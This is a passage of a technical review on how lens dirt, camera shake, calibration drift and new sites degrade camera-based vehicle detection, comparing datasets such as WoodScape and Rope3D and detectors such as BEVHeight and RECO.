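Dirt lowered the WoodScape model's score by 21.8 points. Training on soiled images recovered 13.4 of those points but lowered the score on clean images by 4.5. The recovery would probably be smaller with real dirt, because the same software added the dirt to both the training and the test images. On Cityscapes, the model trained on soiled images scored higher on soiled images than on clean ones. Dirt cannot add information about a street, so the model had probably adapted to how the artificial images looked. The labels also include what lies behind opaque dirt, so part of the score depends on correctly guessing what is hidden.

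In the test on real dirt, a soiling-detection network trained on 8,000 real images reached 73.95% accuracy on 2,000 other real images. Adding 8,000 painted images raised this to 91.71%, while adding the same number of flipped or contrast-adjusted copies left it below 80%. Painted images could not replace real ones, since training on them alone gave only 47.41%.

More realistic synthetic dirt does not guarantee better results. The 2026 truck study used Stable Diffusion, a newer image generator, to paint dirt inside WoodScape's outlines. Adding these images to the training set barely changed the error on WoodScape but worsened the ranking of the real truck clips. In some images, the generator had painted almost opaque dirt in areas labeled "transparent", so the network learned the wrong scale.

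### The 2025 re-examination of WoodScape

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that the public WoodScape images come in runs of seven or eight frames from the same camera and scene. The official division into 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images splits these runs between the two sets, so information about the test images reaches the model during training, a problem called data leakage. This is especially serious for soiling because dirt hardly moves between frames. A network can score well by remembering a particular splash of mud without learning to recognise mud in general.

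They also found three kinds of labelling problem:

- 685 images had plainly wrong labels, such as outlines that stopped partway across the picture;
- 519 had unclear or oversimplified boundaries between classes;
- about 1,375 labelled similar soiling as transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another.

Together, these groups make up about half of the public images if no image belongs to two of them. The confusion between classes in TiledSoilingNet may therefore partly reflect disagreement among the people who drew the labels.

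Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. Nine segmentation networks labelled between 91.2% and 94.0% of the test pixels correctly. Excluding images with wrong or unclear labels made little difference to accuracy and shortened training. Removing the inconsistent ones as well reduced accuracy for most networks, probably because too few images remained. The new test set is small, with only about 65 scenes because each run has seven or eight frames.

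These results do not show how much the leak inflated earlier scores, because the team did not train the same network on both splits. They compare their 94.0% with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet, but the comparison is unsound. They describe the older network's tiles as 4 × 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues divided each whole image into a 4 × 4 grid of tiles. The two networks also used different images.

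The earlier studies used larger, private collections, which may have had the same problem. SoilingNet took every tenth frame of its recordings, and TiledSoilingNet took every fifteenth frame at 30 frames per second, or one every half second. Both kept the mix of classes similar in the training and test sets, but that does not prevent frames from the same recording from ending up in both sets. Das and colleagues also found that ordinary augmentation lowered their validation scores. They suspected that the scenes varied so little that a model could score well by memorising them.

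The earlier detection scores are therefore best treated as upper limits for a new camera with new dirt. The jump from 73.95% to 91.71% may also be overstated, because if the generator learned from recordings that also supplied test images, some of its painted dirt may have closely resembled the test dirt. The segmentation losses are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from comparing the same images with and without dirt.

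### Occluded nuScenes and mud on film

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, built Occluded nuScenes from an existing driving dataset, nuScenes, which has six cameras around a car. They added four kinds of soiling or damage to the images without changing the labels:

- **Dirt:** The software divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid and places random patches in each cell, with stronger patches in bright areas. It then computes clip(old value + α · (M₀ + M₁ + M₂), 0, 255), where the three M terms are layers of patches.
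- **Water:** It smears the image in one direction and blends in a layer of drops, as (1 − α) · smeared + α · drops.
- **Scratches:** It lays pictures of scratches over the image, each with its own transparency.
- **WoodScape patterns:** It takes the outlines of real soiling, softens their edges and blurs the image inside them.

Only dirt and water have the three severity levels, with α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. To compare them, the team measured how far each one lowered structural similarity, a score that is 1 for two identical images:

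| Pattern | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Water | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The dirt and water levels are not equivalent, since the mildest dirt changes the image about as much as the strongest water. The first two water levels are nearly the same. Scratches lowered the score by 0.34 on average, while the WoodScape patterns lowered it by only 0.07 because they blur the scene without adding colour. The dirt formula also doesn't match the optics, because it adds a layer to the image but has no factor like a(x) that dims the scene behind it.

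An older method used a real camera to capture some of the optical effects. For *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), researchers sprayed mud on transparent film, held it over a lens and photographed a white background. Software cut out the mud spots and pasted them onto driving images. The researchers varied the size of the spots and moved and turned the film to get different patterns.

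The spots have realistic soft edges because a real lens blurred them. Their brightness is less realistic because it stays the same whether they are pasted onto a scene in midday sun or one with headlights at night. The blur is also specific to that lens and aperture, so another camera would need new photographs.

The table shows results from both methods. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses:

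| Model | Task | Source of dirt | Clean | Soiled | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | Vehicle segmentation (IoU) | Occluded nuScenes | 47.4 | 34.3 | 72% |
| BEVCar | Map segmentation (IoU) | Occluded nuScenes | 70.9 | 60.1 | 85% |
| BEVFusion | 3D detection (mAP) | Occluded nuScenes | 56.6 | 48.6 | 86% |
| DETR3D, cameras only | 3D detection (mAP) | Mud on film | 34.9 | 14.3 | 41% |
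| MVX-Net, cameras and lidar | 3D detection (mAP) | Mud on film | 61.0 | 45.5 | 75% |
| TransFusion, cameras and lidar | 3D detection (mAP) | Mud on film | 66.9 | 65.5 | 98% |

Kumar and colleagues do not state which pattern or severity level produced their three scores, so readers cannot tell from the table which method is harsher. In the film tests, DETR3D lost more than half its score, while TransFusion lost almost nothing. TransFusion relies mainly on lidar and gains little from its cameras even when they are clean, so its result is weak evidence of how much dirt degrades a vision model.

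### What carries over to a camera on a pole

The optical equation applies to any camera. Gu and colleagues give the front windows of security cameras as an example. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025) describes the same dimming and scattering from muddy water or dirt on window glass.

Dirt affects car and roadside cameras by different amounts, though. A fisheye lens on a car has a very short focal length, so a small speck can block most of its light. Many roadside cameras have longer lenses and wider apertures, and dirt on their housing window is farther from the aperture than dirt on a bare lens would be. If the window in the earlier example were 60 mm away instead of 30 mm, the 10 mm splash would blind about 5 degrees of the view instead of 9.5. But a camera with a 60-degree view would then look through a strip of glass about 74 mm wide instead of 40 mm, and the larger area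 can collect more dirt.

The kind of dirt probably differs too. Tyres throw mud and water at cameras low on a car. A camera several metres up is more likely to collect dust, exhaust film, dried raindrops and spider webs, which can shine brightly under the camera's infrared lamps. A soiling detector trained on WoodScape would need testing on images of this dirt before an agency relied on it. A fixed view should make dirt easier to detect, because software can compare the background with images taken just after cleaning.

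The accuracy losses transfer least well to roadside cameras. DETR3D's result is the most relevant because many roadside systems, like DETR3D, have no lidar. But every image in its test was soiled, and DETR3D locates objects in 3D from several cameras on a car. A single roadside camera that only counts vehicles could lose much less accuracy, or it could miss a whole lane if a splash blocked its view of that lane.

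It is also unclear how quickly a roadside window gets dirty. The six-month cleaning interval mentioned earlier is a maintenance rule, not a measurement of how much accuracy is lost in that time. Campus Security Today's *Let's Be Clear* (2025) notes that cleaning cameras on high poles can require ladders or lifts, so unnecessary visits are expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* describes a laboratory rig that repeatedly soils and cleans lens covers and measures the effect on image quality. The rig can compare coatings, but it cannot show how long a window beside a particular road stays clean.

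Tunnels may be among the worst places for dirty lenses because rain never rinses the glass. Researchers have developed software that rates how dirty a tunnel's number-plate cameras are, but operators would have to link those ratings to missed vehicles or misread plates before using them to schedule cleaning.

An agency could collect the missing data with two identical cameras on one pole, filming the same traffic. Crews would clean one every week and leave the other uncleaned. The difference in recall would show how much the dirt had reduced accuracy after each month, and the paired images would supply the clean copies that WoodScape lacks.

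## Camera shake and drift in the camera's aim

If a roadside camera moves during an exposure, the picture blurs. Movement between exposures, or jitter, shifts the whole picture from one frame to the next. A lasting change in the camera's aim makes the recorded calibration wrong, even when every frame is sharp and steady. Wind and passing trucks cause blur and jitter. *RECO* (Du, He and Lu, 2026) attributes lasting drift to thermal expansion, structural deformation and remounting of the camera.

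### Blur within one frame

When a camera turns sideways or tilts, everything near the middle of the picture moves by about the same number of pixels, whatever its distance. The length of the blur is roughly

blur = f × ω × t

When a camera pans or tilts, the blur in pixels is fωt, where f is the focal length in pixels, ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and t is the exposure time in seconds. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels that turns at 5° (0.087 radians) per second blurs the picture by 2,000 × 0.087 / 50, or 3.5 pixels, in a fiftieth of a second. In a thousandth of a second the blur is less than 0.2 pixels. Rotation about the lens's own axis blurs the edges of the picture but leaves the centre sharp.

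A slight sway of the pole can turn the camera at 5° per second. If the camera's aim swings 0.2° to either side four times a second, its peak rate is 2π × 4 × 0.2, or about 5° per second. The camera is briefly still at each end of the swing, so some frames in the same second of video stay sharp.

At a distance of 80 m, 3.5 pixels of blur covers 14 cm on the road, half the 28 cm that a car at 50 km/h travels during the same exposure. Zooming in doesn't change this, since it enlarges the car and the blur equally.

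Strong blur harms 3D detection as well as the 2D detection tested on OD-VIRAT. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *BEVHeight++*, ran six detectors on nuScenes driving images with simulated motion blur:

| Detector | Clean mAP | Blurred mAP | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.347 | 0.111 | 32% |
| BEVFormer | 0.417 | 0.197 | 47% |
| BEVDepth | 0.412 | 0.213 | 52% |
| BEVHeight++ | 0.423 | 0.245 | 58% |

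The other two detectors retained just over 40%. The scores are reported without a blur length in pixels, so they can't be used to predict the effect of 3.5 pixels of blur. Blur from a camera on a moving car also differs from blur from a camera on a pole, because driving forward smears nearby objects more than distant ones, while rotating the camera smears both equally.

### Jitter between frames

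A shorter exposure reduces blur but not jitter. At 25 frames per second, the swinging camera in the example can shift the picture by almost 7 pixels from one frame to the next.

Simple motion detectors compare each pixel with a stored picture of the empty road. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt beside it 60. If the picture shifts by 7 pixels, the brightness of a 7-pixel-wide strip along each edge of the marking changes by 140, and the software detects this as movement. An edge 300 pixels long produces 2,100 pixels of false movement, more than the 1,800 pixels covered by a distant car measuring 60 by 30. False movement appears along markings, kerbs, signposts and the edges of buildings, but not on plain asphalt, where neighbouring pixels look alike.

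A detector that processes each frame separately has no stored background to compare, so a small shift barely affects it. The shift causes more trouble for the tracker that links the detector's boxes from frame to frame. Where 20 pixels cover one metre of road, a shift of 7 pixels in a twenty-fifth of a second makes a parked car appear to move at about 30 km/h. Many trackers match boxes by their overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU). For a car 100 pixels wide, the boxes before and after the shift have an IoU of 0.87, but for a car 12 pixels wide the IoU is only 0.26. A tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 would lose the small car and keep the large one.

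Software can remove much of the jitter by working out how the camera moved and shifting each frame back. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Good Practices and A Strong Baseline for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, included such a step in a system that finds crashed and stalled vehicles in traffic video. The system combines many frames into a background picture, in which moving vehicles fade away and stopped ones remain, and then runs vehicle detectors on it. A shaking camera interferes with both the background picture and the detection. The stabilisation works as follows:

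1. The software picks out distinctive points, such as corners, and follows them from frame to frame.
2. From their movement, it estimates how far the picture shifted and rotated.
3. A filter smooths the resulting path of the camera, and the software moves each frame to fit the smoothed path.

Points on moving vehicles can distort the estimate, so Zhao and colleagues chose a method designed to tolerate them. They identified the videos that shook badly by setting thresholds on total and average movement.

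The system won the traffic-anomaly track of the 2021 AI City Challenge, a competition run by the chipmaker Nvidia. On 150 test videos, it reached an F1 score of 0.952 with a typical error of 5.3 seconds in the start time. The competition counted a detection as correct only if it fell within 10 seconds of the true start, which capped this error at 10 seconds. Zhao and colleagues did not publish a test with the stabilisation step switched off, so the score is not evidence of how much stabilisation helped. The system's two detectors and its separate method for finding the moment of a collision may also have raised the score.

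Smoothing the camera's path removes fast shaking but leaves slow drift. For a fixed camera, it would be better to align every frame with a picture taken when engineers calibrated the camera. This would also remove slow rotation and keep the calibration roughly valid, but it could not sharpen a blurred frame and would leave an empty strip at the edge of the picture.

Alignment also works less well if the camera moves as well as turns. If the top of the pole moves 5 cm sideways, an object 20 m away shifts by 5 pixels in the image and one 80 m away by only 1.25, so no single shift of the image can correct both.

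### How a tilt error becomes a distance error

To locate a vehicle on the road, software needs the camera's position and orientation relative to the road, called its extrinsics. It also needs the camera's intrinsics, such as focal length, which relate each pixel to a direction from the camera.

Suppose the camera stands at height H above a flat road and sees a point on the road at an angle θ below the horizontal. The pole, the road and the line of sight form a right-angled triangle, in which tan θ = H / d. The distance along the road is therefore

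d = H / tan θ

If the camera tilts without anyone updating the extrinsics, the software uses the wrong θ. For a small error δ, in radians, the distance is wrong by about δ × (H² + d²) / H. Far from the pole, d² is much larger than H², so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. An error in yaw, the camera's left-right direction, moves the vehicle sideways by about d × δ, which grows only in proportion to the distance. These are the results for an 8 m pole and an error of 0.5° in either angle:

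| True distance | Angle below horizontal | Distance error from tilt | Sideways error from yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 21.8° | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| 40 m | 11.3° | 1.9 m | 0.3 m |
| 80 m | 5.7° | 7.7 m | 0.7 m |

The tilt column gives the error when the software uses too small an angle, which places the vehicle too far away. If the angle is too large, the vehicle at 80 m appears 6.5 m too close. Mounting the camera on a 12 m pole reduces the 7.7 m error to 5.1 m. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a tilt of 0.5° moves the picture by only 17 pixels, which an operator could easily overlook.

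Roll, rotation about the lens's axis, raises one side of the picture and lowers the other. Vehicles on the raised side appear too far away and those on the lowered side too close, while those in the middle are barely affected.

Such errors can sharply lower a detector's score even if it finds every vehicle. The IoU of two equal boxes falls below 0.5 once one moves by more than a third of its length, or 1.5 m for a car 4.5 m long. With a tilt error of 0.5° and the 8 m pole, every car facing the camera from more than about 36 m away would count as missed. The same error in yaw would do this only beyond about 70 m, where it shifts a car 1.8 m wide sideways by more than 0.6 m, a third of its width.

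### Predicting height instead of depth

Many 3D detectors have to estimate the distance to each part of the image. BEVDepth, a detector developed for cameras on cars, divides the range from 1 to 104 m into 206 steps and predicts how likely each small patch of the image is to lie in each step. It then places the patch's features at those depths and gathers them onto a bird's-eye-view map, where another part of the network detects vehicles.

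Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *BEVHeight*, argue that depth is a poor quantity to predict from a roadside camera because a distant car's roof and the ground beneath it are almost equally far from the camera. For a camera 8 m up and a roof 1.5 m above the road, the two distances differ by 88 cm when the car is 10 m away and by 14 cm when it is 80 m away. The roof's height above the ground doesn't change with distance, so their detector, BEVHeight, predicts height instead, using 90 steps between −1 and 1 m.

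A height alone doesn't give a position. BEVHeight finds the position by following the line of sight through each pixel until it reaches the predicted height:

P = T₂ · [(H − h) / y] · T₁ · K⁻¹ · [u, v, 1]ᵀ

The formula works from right to left:

1. The pixel's column u and row v, multiplied by the inverse of the intrinsic matrix K, give a point on the line of sight at a depth of 1 from the camera.
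2. T₁ turns the axes so that one of them points straight down. In these axes, y is how far the point lies below the camera.
3. A point at height h above the road lies H − h below the camera, so multiplying by (H − h) / y stretches the line of sight to exactly that level.
4. T₂ converts the result to the coordinates of the map.

For a point straight ahead of the camera, this reduces to d = (H − h) / tan θ, the flat-road formula adjusted for the point's height. A line of sight 5° below the horizontal from an 8 m pole meets the road at 91 m but is still 1.5 m above it at 74 m. Mistaking a roof at that height for the road would place the roof 17 m too far away. BEVHeight spreads each patch's features over all 90 height steps in proportion to the steps' predicted probabilities.

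An error in the predicted height matters less the higher the camera is. If the network is wrong by 10 cm about the height of a point near the ground 80 m away, the estimated position is off by about 1 m from an 8 m pole but by more than 5 m from a camera 1.5 m up. This explains why BEVHeight scored about 0.02 mAP below BEVDepth on nuScenes. On images from a truck with its camera 3.14 m above the ground, BEVHeight again did better, with an AP of 41.0 for cars of moderate difficulty against BEVDepth's 36.8.

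Yang and colleagues later combined the two approaches in BEVHeight++, which builds one map from predicted depth and another from predicted height, then merges them before detecting vehicles.

The formula still needs the correct camera angles, because they determine T₁. If the camera has tilted by 0.5° and the extrinsics are out of date, BEVHeight misplaces the features, just as the simple flat-road calculation does.

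### A new pose with a correct calibration

Yang and colleagues tested how changes in roll and pitch (tilt) affect detectors. They used DAIR-V2X-I, a set of about 10,000 images from cameras mounted at urban intersections in China. For each image, they drew random angles from a normal distribution written as N(0, 1.67), probably in degrees. They then transformed the image as if the camera had rotated by those angles, and adjusted the extrinsics to match.

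The table gives the AP for vehicles of medium difficulty. The BEVHeight++ scores come from its own paper, which used the same test:

| Detector | Original pose | Roll changed | Pitch changed | Both changed | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 50.7 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 16.4 | 32% |
| BEVDepth | 60.8 | 28.3 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 16% |
| BEVHeight | 63.5 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 82% |
| BEVHeight++ | 65.5 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 82% |

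BEVDepth's average score across vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists at three levels of difficulty fell from 41.97 to 5.49, while BEVHeight's fell from 47.15 to 32.37. BEVHeight held up less well on pedestrians and cyclists than on vehicles. At medium difficulty, its AP dropped from 25.5 to 14.0 for pedestrians and from 47.5 to 25.2 for cyclists.

The extrinsics matched the new picture, so the software had the right geometry. The test therefore measures how a detector copes with an unfamiliar pose after recalibration. It does not measure the effect of an outdated calibration. BEVDepth failed because it had learned which depths to expect in each row of the picture. On an 8 m pole, the row that shows the road at 80 m shows it at about 62 m after the camera tilts down by 1.67°, and at about 113 m after it tilts up by the same angle. The heights in that row are still those of roads, cars and people,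 so BEVHeight's predictions remain roughly right.

If unfamiliarity was the problem, training on varied poses should solve much of it, even for a detector that predicts depth. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BEVSpread*, give scores that support this. The detectors in their comparison had trained on images with similar random changes to the camera settings. The scores are again the AP for vehicles of medium difficulty on DAIR-V2X-I:

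| Detector | Original pose | Roll and pitch changed | Focal length also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | 65.2 | 62.6 | 59.9 |
| BEVHeight | 66.0 | 63.1 | 59.9 |
| BEVSpread | 66.9 | 65.8 | 60.7 |

BEVDepth now lost less than 3 points instead of more than 51, about the same as BEVHeight. Most of the earlier loss therefore came from training on too narrow a range of poses, and predicting height was one way to avoid it. The BEVDepth and BEVHeight scores are identical to figures published earlier, so the table is not independent confirmation of them. CoBEV, a detector that combines depth and height, had a similarly small drop in its developers' version of the test, from 68.9 to 66.3 when roll and pitch changed.

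BEVSpread itself addresses a smaller source of error, which comes from dividing the bird's-eye-view map into square cells. Earlier detectors assign each feature to the nearest cell, which can move it by up to 0.57 m when cells are 0.8 m wide. BEVSpread divides the feature among several nearby cells and gives closer cells more weight. It spreads features more widely for distant objects, which cover few pixels. With the camera in its original pose, this raised BEVHeight's AP by about 1 point for vehicles and 5 for pedestrians. The larger gain for pedestrians is expected, because the correction is about as large as a person but smaller than a car.

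The focal length was multiplied by a random factor that averaged 1 and was typically between 0.8 and 1.2. These changes alone degraded all three detectors more than roll and pitch did together. This matters for cameras that operators zoom, like many of those in New York, if the system has the new focal length after each zoom.

### An outdated calibration

When a camera drifts, its images are taken from the new pose, but its extrinsics still describe the old one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, tested this mismatch on the car-mounted cameras of nuScenes. They left the images unchanged and altered only the calibration data, by up to 15° and 10 cm along each axis.

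NCGR builds on BEVFormer, which takes each point on the map, calculates where it should appear in the pictures and collects image features from around that spot. If the extrinsics are wrong, BEVFormer collects features from the wrong spot. NCGR predicts a small vertical and horizontal correction for each map point in each camera's picture, then multiplies it by a strength between 0 and 1 that it sets separately for each camera. During training, the network processes every scene with both correct and altered extrinsics, and a penalty discourages differences between the two resulting maps.

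When five of the six cameras had incorrect extrinsics, NCGR's nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed, fell from 52.0 to 39.7. BEVFormer's score fell from 51.8 to 28.0, and that of CAPE, a detector designed to depend less on exact calibration, fell from 54.3 to 33.2.

When Pan and colleagues switched off the corrections in the trained network, its score dropped to 34.3. That is still 6 points above BEVFormer, so about half of the improvement probably came from training with altered extrinsics rather than from the corrections. The part of the network that sets the strength of the corrections takes only the images as input, and these look the same whether the extrinsics are right or wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that its setting reflects the training data and does not measure the actual error.

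The results may not apply to a single roadside camera on a pole, which has no second view for comparison. A car's cameras have overlapping views, and one of the six still had correct extrinsics in this test. An error of 15° is also far larger than the drift one would expect from a slightly loose mounting.

### RECO's separate corrections for near and far

RECO deals with the same problem on roadside cameras. It uses the image and the recorded extrinsics to predict how far the camera has moved, then corrects the extrinsics before building the map. Each correction has six numbers, three for rotation and three for position.

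Du and colleagues argue that one correction cannot serve the whole scene. Close to the pole, an error in the camera's position matters most, while far away a small rotation matters more. Labelled vehicles are also unevenly distributed over distance, so a network that learns a single correction may fit one range well and neglect the rest. RECO works in four steps:

1. It predicts a boundary between the near and far parts of the scene, starting from 20 m.
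2. It predicts one correction for the near part and another for the far part, and applies each to the recorded extrinsics.
3. It uses each corrected version to calculate where every point on the map appears in the picture.
4. It blends the two results. At distance r, the far version has a weight of g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − b)/τ)), where b is the boundary and τ is 0.5. The near version has a weight of 1 − g.

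With the boundary at 20 m, the far version has a weight of 12% at 19 m and 88% at 21 m, so the change is quick but smooth. The formula for the boundary lets the network move it at most 1 m from its starting value. During training, RECO also projects each labelled 3D box into the picture with the corrected extrinsics and compares it with the labelled 2D box, which gives the network feedback on how well the correction fits.

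The geometry only partly justifies using two corrections. If a camera has turned and moved as one rigid object, a single exact correction fixes the whole scene, near and far. Two corrections can help only because the network's estimates are inexact.

Du and colleagues trained every detector with small random errors in yaw, drawn from N(0, 0.5), and tested them with a lasting shift added. The table gives the AP for cars of easy difficulty on DAIR-V2X-I:

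| Detector | Shift −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVHeight | 18.0 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 51.4 | 10.3 |
| BEVHeight++ | 13.7 | 54.0 | 69.7 | 52.6 | 16.5 |
| CoBEV | 10.0 | 21.9 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 6.4 |
| RECO, one correction | 32.3 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| RECO, two with a sharp boundary | 40.1 | 64.9 | 68.0 | 65.8 | 40.1 |
| RECO, two blended | 49.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 44.4 |

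With a shift of +2, BEVHeight lost 85% of its AP and the full version of RECO lost 37%. At a shift of 1 in either direction, RECO lost almost nothing. RECO processes 17.7 frames per second compared with BEVHeight's 19.8, so the correction reduces speed only slightly.

The noise has no stated units. Degrees are the only plausible reading for yaw, since 2 radians would turn the camera by about 115°. An uncorrected yaw error of 2° shifts a car's estimated position sideways by more than 0.6 m once the car is more than about 17 m away, which is enough to push the IoU of a car facing the camera below 0.5. BEVHeight's collapse at that yaw error is therefore expected from the geometry.

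The version with one correction scored only 33.2 with no lasting shift, which is suspiciously low. BEVHeight, which makes no correction, scored more than twice as high. A properly trained network should at least have been able to leave the extrinsics unchanged, so poor training may account for much of the apparent advantage of separate near and far corrections.

Other figures may also be unreliable, because two tables in the same paper give different results for what appears to be the same test. With no lasting shift, BEVHeight's AP under yaw errors is 67.56 in this comparison but 65.56 in the other table. Under errors in camera height, the two tables give 48.33 and 58.57, a gap of about 10 points, which is larger than many of the differences between detectors.

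CoBEV's results are even harder to reconcile. It scored 31.4 here for cars of easy difficulty with no lasting shift, but 78.6 for easy vehicles in its developers' test, which used larger random changes in roll and pitch. The developers changed different angles than Du and colleagues did and kept the extrinsics correct, but the score of BEVHeight, which has a simpler design, fell much less between the two tests. Du and colleagues trained all the detectors themselves for 50 passes through the data, a third of the number used in the original BEVHeight experiments. This may have been too few for CoBEV, so its low score is weak evidence against the design.

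The tests with errors in camera height are less informative about drift. If the unit is metres, a shift of 1 or 2 is far more than a pole could rise or sink, though an installer could enter a height that is wrong by that much. RECO's AP fell from 72.6 to 57.3 at a shift of +2 and to 31.1 at −2. RECO was not always the best detector, since BEVHeight++ scored 42.5 at −1 and RECO scored 37.4.

RECO's advantage over BEVHeight was smaller for kinds of camera movement that were absent from training. Du and colleagues took the detectors trained on yaw errors and tested them with roll and pitch errors that averaged 1 and had a spread of 1.67. With errors in both angles, RECO scored 58.8 on easy cars and BEVHeight scored 51.1. Both scored just under 6 on pedestrians.

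It is also unclear how RECO detects that the extrinsics are wrong. It might use general clues in the picture, such as the direction of lane markings and the apparent size of cars at different distances. Or, after training on many images with the same fixed background, it might have learned the correct pose for that background and return to it whenever the recorded extrinsics differ from it, which would help only with cameras in the training set. A test on cameras left out of the training would distinguish between these explanations.

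## New sites and unfamiliar camera angles

A model trained on images from other cameras can perform badly on a new one, even if the new camera is clean, steady and correctly calibrated. A different camera height, tilt or lens changes how vehicles look, and a new site changes the background. The images usually still contain the information the model needs, so better training can in principle correct most of the errors. It is hard to tell whether training has corrected them, because many published scores were measured on cameras that also supplied training images.

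### What changes with the camera and the site

A vehicle's apparent shape depends on the camera's height and distance. Suppose a camera 8 m up looks at the back of a car, simplified to a box 1.5 m high and 4.5 m long. From 80 m away, the camera looks down at 6°, and the back of the car appears 1.5 m tall while the roof adds only 0.4 m. From 10 m away, it looks down at 39°, and the back appears 1.2 m tall while the roof adds 2.8 m. A dashcam 1.5 m above the road doesn't capture the roof, so a detector trained on dashcam images has had few examples of cars that are mostly roof.

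A lens's focal length changes how large a vehicle appears in the image. A car 1.8 m wide and 60 m away spans 30 pixels with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 60 pixels with a focal length of 2,000. A 3D detector that learned to estimate distance from size with the shorter lens would place the same car at 30 m when used with the longer one. The roadside dataset Rope3D also spans a much wider range of depths, and more varied viewpoints, than KITTI, a standard dataset recorded from a moving car, according to *LeAD-M3D* (2025).

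Some detectors are designed around the geometry of a car-mounted camera. *MonoGAE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that most single-camera 3D detectors assume the camera looks parallel to the ground, whereas a roadside camera looks down. Some also assume that the camera is 1.65 m above the road. With a camera on an 8 m pole, such a detector would place a vehicle 80 m away at 80 × 1.65 / 8 = 16.5 m, even if it allowed for the tilt.

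Tilt also determines which vehicles the edge of the picture cuts off. In *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane*, Gawroński and Czajewski (2026) located vehicles by predicting the four corners of each vehicle's base. The average error was 2.5 m for vehicles at the edge of the picture and 1.7 m for the rest. The cut-off vehicles were mostly close to the camera, where errors are normally smaller, so truncation probably adds more than 0.8 m to the average error.

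### How a model learns the background

A fixed camera shows the same kerbs, signs and buildings in every training image. If the buses in those images always stop beside one shelter, a network can lower its training error by treating the shelter as evidence of a bus. This shortcut works on that camera, but at another junction the network may report a bus at a shelter where there is none and miss a bus in a lane without a shelter.

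A 3D detector can also memorise the distance for each row of the image, as BEVDepth did. At a new site, the camera's height and tilt both differ, so the memorised distances no longer apply. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, the row 100 pixels above the centre shows the road at 74 m if the camera is 8 m up and tilted down by 10°, but at 30 m if it is 6 m up and tilted down by 15°.

*MOSE* uses this fixed link between pixels and places by storing image features from earlier frames of the same camera. It uses them to estimate how far the real road lies above or below an ideal flat plane. At a new site, the system can collect these features from unlabelled frames. For cars of moderate difficulty at unfamiliar sites, storing features from around the vehicles' bases raised AP from 24.6 to 25.6. Storing features from the whole image lowered AP to 18.0, which suggests that the extra background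 made transfer harder.

Information about the road can still improve detection on familiar cameras. When Yang and colleagues trained MonoGAE to predict the road surface as well as the vehicles, its AP for vehicles of moderate difficulty on DAIR-V2X-I rose from 66.4 to 75.9. They describe the road by its angle and height relative to the camera, because these vary much less than distance. This version scored higher than one based on distance, but small random changes in roll and pitch still reduced the AP of both by about 25 points.

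### Rope3D with familiar and new cameras

Testing on cameras that were left out of training entirely can reveal such shortcuts, because the score then measures transfer to new sites. If researchers instead assign frames to the training and test sets at random, both sets contain images from every camera, and a model that has memorised the backgrounds scores well. Leaving days between the training and test frames removes near-duplicates, like those in WoodScape, but not the shared background.

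*Rope3D* (2022) introduced 50,000 images with more than 1.5 million labelled 3D objects, from cameras with different specifications, mounting positions and viewpoints. According to *CoBEV* (2023), the images cover 26 intersections and the labels cover objects up to 200 m away. Models can be tested in a "homologous" setting, where the training and test images come from the same scenes, or a "heterologous" setting, where the test scenes are new and the cameras may differ too.

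The developers of MOSE published scores for their detector and for BEVHeight in both settings. The table gives the 3D AP. The last column repeats the test on new scenes but accepts any prediction with an IoU of at least 0.1 instead of 0.5:

| Detector | Vehicles | Familiar scenes | New scenes | New scenes, IoU 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVHeight | Cars | 74.6 | 18.6 | 75.0 |
| MOSE | Cars | 76.7 | 25.6 | 76.1 |
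| BEVHeight | Trucks and buses | 48.9 | 9.7 | 34.5 |
| MOSE | Trucks and buses | 64.7 | 11.0 | 45.5 |

On new scenes, BEVHeight kept 25% of its score for cars and MOSE kept 33%. For trucks and buses, both kept 20% or less, and MOSE's 16-point lead over BEVHeight on these large vehicles shrank to about 1 point.

The relaxed test shows that the detectors found most of the cars but put them in the wrong place. Lowering the IoU threshold to 0.1 raises the error allowed along the length of a 4.5 m car from 1.5 to 3.7 m. An agency that only counts cars might therefore hardly notice the move to a new site, but the errors would be a serious problem for one that warns drivers about a stopped car in a particular lane. Scores for trucks and buses are low even in the relaxed test, so the detectors probably also missed many of them or reported vehicles that weren't there.

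The two settings are not perfectly comparable. The MOSE team made its own heterologous split, with 16 scenes for training and 5 for testing, and appears to have used a smaller image network on it. The scores on new scenes are for moderate difficulty, but the published table for familiar scenes gives no difficulty level. These differences could explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it, because on new scenes BEVHeight scored only 20.3 and MOSE only 31.1 even on easy cars.

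Even detectors trained on several datasets at once, such as Cube R-CNN, do poorly on datasets they have not seen, according to the thesis *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025). The thesis suggests that these detectors have too little training data and that their networks are not designed to handle perspective.

### Road conditions across New York State

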